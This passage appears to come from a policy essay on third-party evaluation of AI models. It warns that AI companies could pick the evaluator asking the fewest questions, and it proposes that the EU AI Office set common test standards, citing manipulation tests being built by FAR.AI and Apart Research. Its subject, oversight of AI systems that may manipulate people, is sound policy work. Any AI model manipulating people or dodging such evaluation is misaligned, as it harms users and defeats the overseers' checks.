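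Having several evaluators creates a different danger, which also arose in the prison camps in Bosnia. An AI company could choose the evaluator that asks the fewest questions. Common minimum standards would make this harder. The EU AI Office has the authority to enforce such standards in Europe, though Founders Pledge says the office lacks the capacity and relies on nonprofits for help. FAR.AI is already developing manipulation tests for a consortium that works with the office, and Apart Research is running its own. The office could require every company to pass one agreed set of tests while leaving both groups free to look for problems those tests miss.
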